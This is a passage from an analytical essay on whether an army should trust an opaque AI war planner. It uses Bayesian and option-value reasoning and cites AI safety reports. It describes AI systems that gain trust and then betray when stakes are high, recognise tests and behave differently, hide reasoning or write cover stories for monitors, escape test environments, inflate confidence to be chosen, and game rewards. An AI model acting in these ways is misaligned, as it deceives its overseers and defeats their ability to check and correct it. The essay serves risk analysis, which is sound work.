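Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the second kind, arguing that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about and that would show up across many situations. The argument relies on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of the training process, and tests of the finished models. All of this depends on the report's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If a model can't hide misalignment, failing to find any is good evidence that there is none. The commander can't rely on this argument as easily, because the planner is by assumption more capable than the people overseeing it. The report also acknowledges that Anthropic's models may have stronger covert capabilities,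 and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Outside review has given limited help. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact, but did neither.

Good behaviour in training may not carry over to an unfamiliar task such as planning a siege. Kutasov and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is encouraging because the training carried over from giving advice to acting, which is quite different. But when they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test without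 improving on separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A planner could therefore do well on every test its developer used and still behave differently in war.

Monitoring is also getting harder. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gave people something to check. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make this checking possible were weakening. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, some of whom describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for their monitors. If that is accurate,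 it is the most worrying evidence here, because the port planner would resemble those internal models more than the public ones. But the sources are anonymous, and a model that writes a false account of its reasoning may be hiding a shortcut rather than a long-term aim.

None of this gives a single value for h. A commander could defend reading Anthropic's "very unlikely" as about 2 percent, or starting from Carlsmith's 25 percent. Suppose headquarters settles on 10 percent.

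### What fifty harmless plans prove

The natural next step is to look at how the planner has behaved. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The value of such a record depends on what a disloyal planner would have done in the same period. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Such a person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services. An enemy has as much reason to do this as a friend, until it can gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it.

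A simple inequality captures the enemy's choice. Let b be what the planner's hidden objective gains from betrayal today, q the chance that the staff notice, and V the value to the planner of remaining trusted. It should betray when

b > q × V

If betrayal in a supply plan would gain the planner b = 1, the staff would notice half the time, and continued trust is worth V = 40, then the expected loss of 20 outweighs the gain and the planner writes an honest plan. At the port b might be 60, and the same planner would betray. It would also betray for a smaller gain if it expected to be replaced next month, because V would then be small. Trusting it earlier was still reasonable, since the honest supply plans helped the army.

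Suppose the planner has written fifty minor plans, none of which did any harm. One way to estimate the risk from the next plan is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and gives a failure rate of 1/52, or 1.9 percent. This assumes that the fifty-first plan is as likely to do harm as each of the first fifty was, but a planner with another aim may wait for a particular plan to pursue it.

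Bayes' rule asks instead how probable the record would be under each hypothesis. A loyal planner would certainly produce it, if honest mistakes are left aside. If a hostile planner would betray in 1 percent of minor plans, and the staff would recognise every betrayal, it would get through all fifty without betraying with probability 0.99^50, or 0.605. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the planner has a hidden objective than if it has none, is therefore 0.605. Starting from h = 10 percent,

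h after fifty plans = (0.1 × 0.605) / (0.1 × 0.605 + 0.9) = 6.3 percent

If a hostile planner would never betray in a minor plan, the likelihood ratio is 1, and h stays at 10 percent however many harmless minor plans the commander sees. If it would betray in 1 percent of minor plans, the commander would need to see 239 harmless ones to bring h down to 1 percent. If it would betray in one in a thousand, the commander would need about 2,400.

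Real records are weaker evidence than this because loyal planners also fail. If a loyal planner fails 20 percent of the time, an equally skilled planner that sabotages 1 percent of its otherwise sound plans fails 20.8 percent of the time. If the staff can't tell sabotage from bad judgment, fifty plans with ten failures would reduce h only from 10 to 9.9 percent. Investigating the failures could help more than recording more successes, provided the investigators can recognise sabotage.

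A long clean record also changes which kind of hostile planner is more likely. Suppose the initial 10 percent is split equally between two kinds. Impatient planners betray in 1 percent of minor plans and have a 50 percent chance of betraying at the port. Patient planners never betray in minor plans but have a 90 percent chance of betraying at the port. After fifty harmless minor plans, h falls to 8.2 percent, and patient planners account for more than 60 percent of that. With an endless clean record, h would approach 5.3 percent, all of it from patient planners. The average s for the port would rise from 70 to 90 percent, so p would fall only from 7 to 4.7 percent.

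The more important change in p comes from the operation itself. With h at 6.3 percent, p is 0.06 percent for another minor plan, where s is 1 percent. If s rises to 80 percent for the relief of the port, p is 5 percent, just under the 5.7 percent threshold for refusing. It would be 8 percent if the commander had learned nothing from the record. The decision therefore depends on whether a hostile planner would have slipped up occasionally in minor operations. Using the 1.9 percent from counting, the commander would have executed the plan in either case.

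### An adviser that only wants to be used

A planner can mislead a commander about its chances of success without being hostile. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself, with certain success, or pay an AI agent to try it for less than her own cost. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Some agents are honest, and others are strategic and care only about fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how capable it is, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it.

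The user should delegate if the chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r, where e is the cost of doing the task herself, c the fee and r the value of success. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, she needs a 70 percent chance. With an honest report, she would know exactly when to delegate, but Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If she believed every confident report was honest, she would put a failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent would then bluff, because it wouldn't lose any reputation by doing so.

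Bluffing also tends to increase with trust in the version of the game where she hires the agent only after a confident report. A strategic agent always claims high confidence if its reputation can survive one failure, but if one failure would ruin its reputation and it values future fees, it bluffs only some of the time. A commander might therefore get the least informative forecasts from a planner with an excellent reputation.

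Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This was less than the theory predicts, because the model underestimated how secure its reputation was. In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 82 percent but its accuracy was 73 percent. Inside the game, this gap doubled. Of the answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence, 87 percent were correct outside the game and 74 percent inside it.

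In the port example, suppose a planner reports 90 percent confidence and failures cost 10, as before. If loyal plans then succeed 87 percent of the time, the break-even probability of subversion is 6.9 percent. If they succeed 74 percent of the time, it is 4.6 percent. These success rates come from mathematics questions, so the exact figures don't transfer to a siege, but an incentive to be chosen could plausibly affect any forecast that determines whether an army uses the planner.

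A sceptical user can recover only part of the loss. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting would deprive the user of 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent inflated its reports, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell many of the hard tasks from the easy ones. The loss is smaller with more able agents, but it doesn't disappear. These results bear more on G and the rate of honest-looking failures than on h, since the strategic agent only wants its fee. The model also gives the user the safe option of doing the task herself with certain success, which the commander's staff don't have in the port case.

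### Tests the planner cannot tell from real operations

A hostile planner can behave well in minor plans and badly in decisive ones only if it can tell them apart. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who can't restrict or punish a possibly misaligned AI but can simulate its task and keep it from knowing whether it is being tested. With enough tests, the principal can expose a misaligned AI before the real task or give it a reason to behave well in that task.

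Suppose the planner faces fifty realistic simulations of the relief of the port and one real operation, cannot tell them apart, and works for a staff that would recognise any subversion in a test. A hostile planner that subverts each of the 51 with probability x will pass every test and then subvert the real operation with probability (1 − x)^50 × x. Its best choice is x = 1/51, which gives it a 0.7 percent chance of success. If h is 10 percent before the tests, p after fifty clean results is about 0.08 percent, a hundredth of what it was when s was 80 percent.

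But the planner may recognise the tests as tests. If there is a 20 percent chance that a hostile planner can do this, and would then wait for the real operation, p is back to about 2 percent however many tests it passes. It would be very hard to fake a war convincingly for a planner that reads live intelligence and notices patterns better than its commanders do. The staff must also recognise a subverted plan during the test, and they may not be able to if the simulator is flawed. The method works best for narrow tasks that recur often and have results people can check, and the relief of the port is not that kind of task.

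### When several planners agree

Hill and Blair suggest a different check, borrowed from artillery. Before a gun fires, two teams calculate the firing data separately, and the mission goes ahead only if their answers match. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems could work on the same military problem. A commander would trust a plan they converged on, and people would examine any disagreements.

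This can be very good evidence if the planners' errors really are independent. Let p start at 8 percent, and assume that other planners always back a sound plan but that each has a 20 percent chance of backing a subverted one. If three back the plan, p falls to 0.07 percent. But the planners may share a cause of failure, such as similar training that gave them similar aims, or a common flaw in how they assess risk. If the chance of such a cause is c, and r is the chance that an independent planner backs a subverted plan, the chance that n planners all back it is

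c + (1 − c) × r^n

As n grows, the second term disappears and c remains. The results for c = 10 percent are as follows.

| Other planners that agree | p if errors are independent | p with a 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 0.92% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.86% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.86% |

Agreement from planners beyond the third adds almost nothing. Replacing one of the three with a planner built differently, if one is available, would be better than adding a fourth of the same kind.

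It is realistic to worry that faults in different planners share a cause. According to Fortune, Marks pointed out that models "from multiple developers" had broken out of secure test environments, and Mills says reinforcement learning drives both rapid progress and the gaming of rewards. Two companies that reward models in similar ways may produce similar faults. Carlsmith was also particularly concerned about AIs that have similar motivations by default, and about AIs that coordinate with one another. Gun crews differ from planners in both respects. They make separate arithmetic errors, everyone knows their target, and an observer can see where the shell lands.

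Agreement is also less informative about opaque plans, which need it most. Such a plan is valuable because it is original, so another planner may fail to find it or may reject it even if it is sound. If an independent planner backs a sound opaque plan only half the time, and the 10 percent chance of a shared cause applies to sound plans as well, three endorsements reduce p from 8 to 4.2 percent, not to 0.9. A commander who insists on unanimity will also reject most such plans, including most of the sound ones. Hill and Blair's other use of several planners, treating disagreement as a reason to investigate, works better. If a second planner objects that the long-range missiles are protecting a particular airfield, the staff have a specific claim to check.

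### How much a clean audit could change

The commander might also ask specialists to examine the planner for hidden objectives by testing its behaviour, reading its reasoning or studying its internal workings. If an audit catches nine in ten planners with hidden objectives and passes every loyal one, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers h from 10 to 1.1 percent.

The nine-in-ten figure would have to come from trials on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden objectives. The planner may be better at concealment than those models. If there is a one in three chance that the audit doesn't work on it at all, the likelihood ratio is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 0.4, and h falls only to 4.3 percent. Repeating the audit can bring the ratio close to a third but not below it, for the same reason that adding similar planners stops helping.

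A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes, and METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. A planner that can conceal its planning would have an advantage over the researcher, and reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor. For a planner more capable than its auditors, a ratio of about a half therefore seems easier to defend than a tenth.

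Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. To bring p from 8 percent to below the 5.7 percent threshold, the audit needs a likelihood ratio under about 0.69, which means catching roughly a third of planners with hidden objectives. A ratio of 0.5 would be enough, reducing p to 4.2 percent. If a subverted plan could do ten times as much harm, the threshold would be 1 percent even before allowing for honest mistakes, and the audit would have to catch almost nine in ten. Repeating the audit could not achieve that if there were a one in three chance that the method failed against this planner.

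## When is it worth waiting before acting?

An audit takes time, but the ships for the port must load by six tomorrow morning, and the next sailing is five days later. If the commander had to choose between the two plans now, a positive expected value would be reason enough to execute the opaque one. It isn't enough when the commander can wait, because the air force can't get its missiles back if it fires them now and the staff discover on the third day that the plan was subverted. If the air force waits and the staff discover that the plan was sound, it can still fire them at the end of the week.

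Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that people who expect to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible than a comparison of average benefits suggests. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a simplified example in which a government can keep a forest or clear it for farming. Nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, but the government will find out in the next period. Clearing it then is worth 140 either way, while keeping it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. A government that waits therefore gets 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, while one that has committed to preservation gets 320 or 60. A government that has already cleared the forest can't use the new information.

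Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar argument to business investment in 1994. They compared a firm that could build a factory to the holder of a financial option, who can buy a share at a set price but doesn't have to. A firm that builds the factory gives up the option of building it later or not at all, so it should count that option's value as part of the factory's cost.

The closest match to the commander's problem is *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983), which describes a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. Under the rule in the working-paper version (Bernanke, 1980), an investor should commit only if the loss from delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In one of the paper's examples, energy exporters have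 just formed a cartel, and firms in an importing country can build either energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. Investment can collapse while nobody knows how long the cartel will last, even though building machines looks better in every period than leaving resources idle.

### A two-period model of the relief

Suppose the staff have a chance *q* of learning during the five days whether the plan is sound or subverted. If it is sound, executing it at the later sailing brings a fraction *d* of the gain G, because the garrison will be weaker by then. The loss L from a subverted plan is the same on either date. The calculation again leaves out honest mistakes and keeps the value of the understood plan at zero throughout.

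Executing now is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If the commander waits and the staff learn the truth, the army executes a sound plan and drops a subverted one. If they learn nothing, the commander faces the original choice with a smaller gain, and what waiting is worth depends on what the commander would then do. A commander who would still execute gets the reduced gain whenever the plan is sound, and suffers the loss only when it is subverted and the staff failed to find out:

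(1 − p) × d × G − (1 − q) × p × L

Subtracting the value of executing now leaves a simple condition. Waiting is better when

q × p × L > (1 − p) × (1 − d) × G

This is Bernanke's rule applied to the port. The left side is the loss the army can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the gain it can expect to give up.

A commander who would not execute without further evidence gains from waiting only if the staff learn that the plan is sound, so waiting is worth q × (1 − p) × d × G. That is more than executing now when

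p × L > (1 − p) × G × (1 − q × d)

In the basic case G is 10 and L is 100. Let q be 0.5, so the staff have an even chance of learning the truth, and let d be 0.8, so the delay reduces the gain by a fifth. Executing late without new evidence is worthwhile if p is below 7.4 percent (8/108), so the first condition applies below that value. It becomes 50p > 2 × (1 − p), and waiting beats executing once p passes 2/52, or 3.8 percent. By comparison, the break-even probability for choosing between executing and refusing was 9.1 percent.

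| Chance of subversion | Execute now | Wait five days | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 20% | −12 | 3.2 | 0 |

Headquarters' figure of 5 percent was low enough to justify executing the plan when the only alternative was to refuse it, but it justifies waiting when a later sailing is available.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which a staff could easily confuse. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the value of learning once one has decided to postpone (Arrow and Fisher's quantity) from the net value of being able to postpone (Dixit and Pindyck's). At a p of 5 percent, learning is worth 2.5 units to a commander who waits, which is the *option value of delay*. Waiting also reduces the expected gain by 1.9 units, so the net value is 0.6. A staff that mistook the 0.6 for the value of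 learning and subtracted the 1.9 again would get −1.3 and tell the commander to sail tomorrow.

When to act depends on what the army could learn by waiting as well as on the plan's expected value. Bernanke points out that an investor may be right to make a barely profitable investment today and postpone a hugely profitable one. Suppose another plan has the same G and L as the one for the port and an 8.5 percent chance of subversion. Executing it is worth only 0.65, but the army should go ahead if nobody will learn anything more about it. A plan with stakes ten times as large and a 5 percent chance of subversion is worth 45 if executed now, but 51 if the army waits and has the same prospects of learning as at the port.

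### Why only bad news is worth waiting for

The option value in the first condition, q × p × L, doesn't include G. Waiting has value because the commander might discover a reason not to execute the plan. The chance of discovering that the plan is even better than it looks adds nothing. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that good news doesn't add to the value of waiting because a firm that invests today will collect the profits from later good news just as surely as a firm that waits for it. Delay forfeits a fixed amount in Bernanke's model but a share of the gain at the port, so a larger G is a reason to act sooner.

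By the same principle, the staff can look for signs that the plan is subverted and don't need proof that it is sound. Suppose a check exposes half of all subverted plans, never raises a false alarm, and can't confirm that any plan is sound. At a p of 5 percent, waiting for this check is worth 5.1 units, the same as waiting for an even chance of learning the whole truth, because a commander who hears nothing bad would execute the plan in either case.

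False alarms can cancel the benefit of waiting. If a check that catches half of the subverted plans also rejects one sound plan in ten, waiting is worth 4.3 units, less than the 4.5 from executing now. A nervous staff that finds every unfamiliar plan suspicious can therefore make waiting the worse choice.

Waiting can also reveal honest mistakes. Suppose again that one loyal plan in five fails, with a loss of 10, and that five days give the staff an even chance of catching either such a failure or subversion. The probability of subversion above which waiting beats executing then falls from 3.8 to 1.2 percent. If the staff could catch only honest mistakes, they would have to catch more than four in five to make up for the fifth of the gain lost to delay.

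The case for waiting applies even to a commander who enjoys risk, because Bernanke's result does not depend on risk aversion. There is some evidence that people behave as the theory recommends. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take less irreversible positions.

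### What could the staff learn in five days?

The most uncertain number in the calculation is q. Inspection, explanation and simulation have already failed to show whether the plan is good. If five more days of them would also fail, q is zero, and the army would lose a fifth of the gain and learn nothing. The OECD chapter states that delay gains nothing if people can't resolve their ignorance, and Bernanke finds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if it won't shrink soon. Even a commander who is deeply unsure about the planner should choose between the two plans now if they expect to be just as unsure next week.

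The following table gives the value of p above which waiting is better than executing the plan, depending on the chance of learning the truth and how much of the gain remains after waiting.

| Chance of learning the truth | 95% of the gain remains | 80% remains | 50% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.2% |

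If waiting offers a 10 percent chance of learning the truth but would lose a fifth of the gain, the threshold is 8.4 percent, close to the original 9.1. A commander who puts p at 5 percent should wait only if q, the chance of learning the truth, is above 38 percent. At a p of 8 percent, a q of 16 percent is enough, because executing now is worth so little that waiting gives up almost nothing. At a p of 2 percent, the staff would have to be nearly certain of learning the truth.

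The enemy's movements are the quickest source of evidence. If the planner has forecast that ammunition trains will start using the obscure rail junction by the third day, reconnaissance aircraft can look for them. But a correct forecast mostly shows that the planner understands the enemy, and a hostile planner of equal skill would make the same one. The staff would do better to test a claim that must be true for the plan to be safe. For example, leaving the depot unguarded for four days may make sense only if the nearest enemy brigade is about to move away. If the brigade stays, the commander should not execute the plan, whether the planner was mistaken or lying. The staff could get this kind of evidence within five days, but only for the parts of the plan whose purpose they understand well enough to identify such a claim.

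Tests of the planner are slower. The staff could run an existing audit in a few days, but q includes only what the delay adds. If headquarters had already used a clean audit to bring p down to 5 percent, running it again would add very little. Developing a better test is likely to take weeks or months, and the port has only three weeks of food. Even METR's exercise inside Anthropic took several weeks.

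Human analysts may eventually work out why the plan makes sense, as Go players came to understand Move 37. For a plan involving three divisions, an air force and an enemy who reacts, this could easily take months, and the enemy will have moved long before then. The planner may also improve faster than the analysts learn. Still, they can study the thirty plans the army has already carried out, find out which of the planner's habits had good reasons behind them, and use that knowledge on the next plan.

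That work has to start before the siege does. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a similar point about firms adopting AI. A firm that only waits sees the technology improve but builds no capability of its own. A limited pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs. Carrying out part of the plan at the port might serve as a pilot if a part could reveal anything about the whole. An army that has made no such investment will probably have a q well below one half for a five-day delay.

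In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier finds that the argument for waiting can disappear when making the irreversible commitment is the only way to get new information. The paper's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

Acting can be worthwhile even above the break-even probability if it teaches the army enough about the planner. Suppose h is 12.5 percent and s is 80 percent, which makes p 10 percent, and the army faces a second operation as important as the port. Executing the port plan is worth −1 on its own. But if the plan turns out to be sound, h falls to 2.8 percent, and using the planner for the second operation has an expected value of 7.6. The port plan has a 90 percent chance of being sound, so the chance to learn from it adds 6.8 units of expected value, which more than offsets the expected loss at the port. But this reasoning fails if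 a hostile planner would wait for the second operation, because the port plan would then succeed and give the army false confidence in the planner.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The model so far assumes that the understood plan is as good in five days as it is tomorrow, so waiting is never worse than refusing. That assumption is unlikely to hold at a besieged port. Suppose the delay takes 4 units off the value of the understood plan, because fewer of the wounded will live to use the corridor. With q and d as before, the commander should execute the opaque plan if p is below 4 percent, wait if it is between 4 and 33 percent, and send the army up the coast road tomorrow if it is higher. Pauker and Kassirer found the same three zones for a doctor who can treat, test or do neither. A commander who is already fairly sure that the plan is subverted has no reason to delay relief of a starving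 garrison so that the staff can confirm it.

The port might also fall during the five days. If its fall is worth −40 and p is 5 percent, a 1.3 percent chance that it falls would cancel the advantage of waiting over executing now. If p is 8 percent, the advantage of waiting is larger, and a 5.7 percent chance would cancel it. These are small probabilities for a starving city under attack. The commander might reasonably put more effort into estimating how long the garrison can hold than into refining p by another percentage point.

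The OECD's chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments that postpone action avoid sinking money into controls they may not need, but warming continues in the meantime and some of its damage is permanent. Irreversibility is therefore not always a reason to wait. In war, an opportunity can also be lost permanently if the enemy closes the gap before the army is ready. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much each course would destroy and whether useful evidence will arrive before the losses from waiting.

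A low d is only a reason to act now rather than later. It doesn't show that acting is better than refusing. At a p of 20 percent, the opaque plan is worth −12 tomorrow even if there is no later sailing. People who want to act will often claim that the opportunity is closing. Nagano's warning about Japan's oil stocks was in effect an argument that d was small and shrinking, and he was right about the oil. When an opportunity is closing, the cause also deserves a check, since an enemy may be able to shorten the time available.

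How much option value matters relative to other factors varies from case to case. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, in the port case, adding the later sailing lowers the threshold for executing by a factor of about two and a half, whereas a tenfold disagreement about L moved the original threshold by a factor of nine.

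### Does expecting to learn always favour caution?

For an all-or-nothing choice, better prospects of learning can never strengthen the case for the irreversible act. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof. Information has no value to someone who has already made the irreversible choice, so expecting more of it doesn't change the value of that choice. It can only raise the value of keeping both choices open. If the commander would wait with a q of 30 percent, the commander would also wait with 60 percent, provided the delay does no more harm.

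Many decisions about an AI planner are matters of degree, such as how many operations an army should entrust to it this year. The army may know that a much better audit will be ready next year, but that does not necessarily mean it should rely on the planner less until then. Epstein found that when today's choice limits tomorrow's without fixing it completely, the prospect of learning more is not always a reason for more caution now. In a model of saving, for example, consuming wealth is irreversible, yet people who expect to learn sooner do not always consume less.

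In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when the intuition holds for a substance that may prove toxic, where the harm grows with the total amount consumed over two periods. Expecting better science has two opposite effects on how much people consume today. They can adjust their later consumption to what they learn, which makes them better off on average and less worried about the future, so they consume more now. But their later exposure will also vary more, because they will consume heavily after good news, and this gives them a reason to consume less now.

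Two properties of the function v, which measures how much people value consumption, determine which effect is stronger. *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save in response to future risk. Gollier and colleagues show that, for small risks and risks with only two possible outcomes, better information leads people to consume less today if and only if P ≥ 2A, provided they can still reverse the accumulation later. In the common case where v′ = x^(−γ), A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't assume the condition holds.

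In their numerical example, with γ at 0.5, a signal that can shift even odds to 70–30 cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the substance once it has accumulated, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, the same signal raises initial consumption. Adding the constraint pushes consumption down, so the overall effect can go in either direction.

If the harm from a disloyal planner grows with an army's accumulated dependence on it, the same reasoning applies. The army might rely on the planner more this year because it expects to learn from the audit when to stop. That makes sense only if it can stop. An army that has dismissed its planning staff can't rebuild it in a month, so part of the argument for caution still holds. But caution can also involve spending that can't be recovered. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Kolstad on pollution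 control, in which a society that has built expensive equipment can't get its money back if the pollution proves harmless. Similarly, an army that trains hundreds of extra officers to do without the planner can't recover what it spent if the planner proves loyal.

Economists disagree about how often expecting to learn more favours acting boldly now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the conditions given by Gollier and colleagues are sufficient for caution but not necessary, so caution can still be right when those conditions don't hold. They regard the exceptions as special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise finds that expecting to learn favours caution more widely than most economists recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in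 one period for another. An army at war may well be in that position, since it can't easily make up next year for a battle it loses this year. A coming audit is therefore a good reason to postpone a single irreversible operation that can wait, but a much less certain reason to use the planner less in the meantime.

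## How does an enemy who gains from delay change the answer?

If the commander spends five days checking the plan, the enemy can use them to dig in around the port and wait for the garrison to run out of food. People who want armed forces to adopt AI quickly argue that hesitation is therefore the greater danger. This view became official US policy in January 2026.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

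In a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race that speed wins. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that barriers in areas including testing and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

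The argument relies heavily on learning. Forces that put a system into operators' hands discover its faults within days and can update it faster than the enemy can adapt. Hegseth asked for small teams, tight deadlines and projects in which failure speeds up improvement. This approach suits failures an army can recover from. An army that loses two divisions and its main depot may have no chance to use what it learns about its planner.

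The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which Harvard students argued assigned sides. The team defending American policy held that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, because a decisive advantage could settle a contest between great powers. It therefore preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later. The other team replied that winning a race is not a strategy, and that AI could outgrow the ability of institutions to govern it. Both teams agreed that the country had to move quickly, but not on whether the current policy was sufficient.

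The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's AI strategy, approved in July 2026, repeats Hegseth's trade-off. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that the strategy will push decisions about risk to the lowest level. That could make the Navy faster, but junior officers usually know more about what an operation might gain than about what its failure would expose elsewhere. In the port example, such an officer might estimate G well but L poorly.

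President Trump's own instructions are more demanding. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum of 5 June, also calls for faster adoption, but it requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to take corrective action. The commander could monitor the opaque plan only while it was being carried out, and could not correct it once the air force had fired its missiles.

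### What would have to be true

Hegseth's claim can be written as an inequality. In the two-period model, q is the chance of learning the truth during the delay and d the fraction of the gain that remains afterwards. For a commander who would still execute later without new evidence, acting now is better than waiting when

(1 − p) × (1 − d) × G > q × p × L

The left side is the expected loss from moving slowly. The right side is the part of the subversion risk that moving slowly would remove. Hegseth compares the loss from moving slowly with the whole risk of imperfect alignment. His memorandum doesn't define alignment, but if he means the expected loss from subversion, that risk equals p × L. This is larger than the right side whenever q is below 1, so his claim is stronger than the case for speed requires.

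At the port, with p at 5 percent, d at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the delay would lose 1.9 units and remove 2.5 of the 5 units of risk. The claim is false on these figures, and the commander should wait. If q were 0.3, the delay would remove only 1.5 units of risk, less than the 1.9 it would lose, so the commander should act at once even though the claim would still be false.

With the other inputs unchanged, acting quickly would also be right if the delay destroyed more than about 26 percent of the gain, or if a subverted plan caused a loss of less than 76 units instead of 100. Both are claims about one operation, so whoever makes them must support them with evidence about the port.

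The memorandum also applies to chatbots for three million personnel and to Agent Network, whose work extends from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A routine supply plan might have a tenth of the port's stakes (G = 1 and L = 10) and a 0.06 percent chance of subversion. If q and d are the same as at the port, waiting loses 0.2 units and removes 0.003 units of risk. Acting at once is better because the loss from waiting is more than sixty times the risk it removes.

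If an army has a thousand such supply plans and one port to relieve, delaying everything would lose it about 202 units, while the total risk of subversion is 11. Hegseth's claim then holds for the army's work as a whole, where the loss from delay is about eighteen times the risk of subversion, but not for the port. A general policy in favour of speed can be sensible and still be wrong for the few operations where a planner with a hidden objective would be most likely to act.

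How much harm delay does is also disputed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates AI rather than on who fields the most advanced system first. If they are right, an extra month of testing does less harm than the image of a race suggests. They support removing bureaucratic barriers, and they worry mainly about unreliable systems, not disloyal ones. But they also say the Pentagon is losing its ability to check what it buys. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

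Cuts like these lower q. An army with few evaluators will learn little from a delay, so waiting becomes less worthwhile. In the port example, when q is 50 percent, the commander should wait if the probability of subversion is above 3.8 percent. When q is 10 percent, that threshold rises to 8.4 percent. The planner is just as dangerous as before, but the army is less able to use the extra time. If a later commander finds that waiting is pointless, an earlier decision to hurry may be the cause.

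### Urgency and a worsening alternative

An enemy who gains from delay can change the calculation in two ways, and arguments for speed often combine them. Time pressure lowers d, because the opaque plan achieves less if the army carries it out later. A stronger enemy can also make the understood plan worse. Only this second effect raises the break-even probability for choosing between the two plans.

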